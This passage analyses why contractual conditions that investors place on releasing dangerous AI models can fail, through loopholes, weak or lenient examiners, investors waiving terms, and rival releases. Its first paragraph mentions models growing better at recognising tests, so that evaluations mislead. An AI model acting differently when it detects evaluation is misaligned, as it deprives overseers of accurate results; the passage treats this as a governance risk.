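Careful wording cannot remove every loophole. The company could argue that a model is weak enough to be exempt, or let a partner publish it. Limits written in 2026 may also fail to cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The examiner could be too lenient with the company that pays it, or lack the skill to find what a determined attacker would. As models get better at recognising tests, even a good examiner may get a misleading result.

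An investor may stop enforcing a condition it set on releases. A venture fund near the end of its ten-year term needs to sell its shares, and a release that attracts customers could raise their price. New investors may also insist on dropping the condition before they pay for the next model. Many funding contracts let a majority of a class of shareholders change the terms, so a small investor could lose the condition even if it objects. It could ask for a right that only it can give up, but that would make the condition harder to obtain.

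Finally, the condition binds only one developer. If a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, holding back a second one prevents little harm and loses the company customers. The contract could allow a release in that case, but the danger could then grow a little with each release. Fixed limits avoid this, but they sometimes require the developer to withhold a model when people can already download a very similar one.
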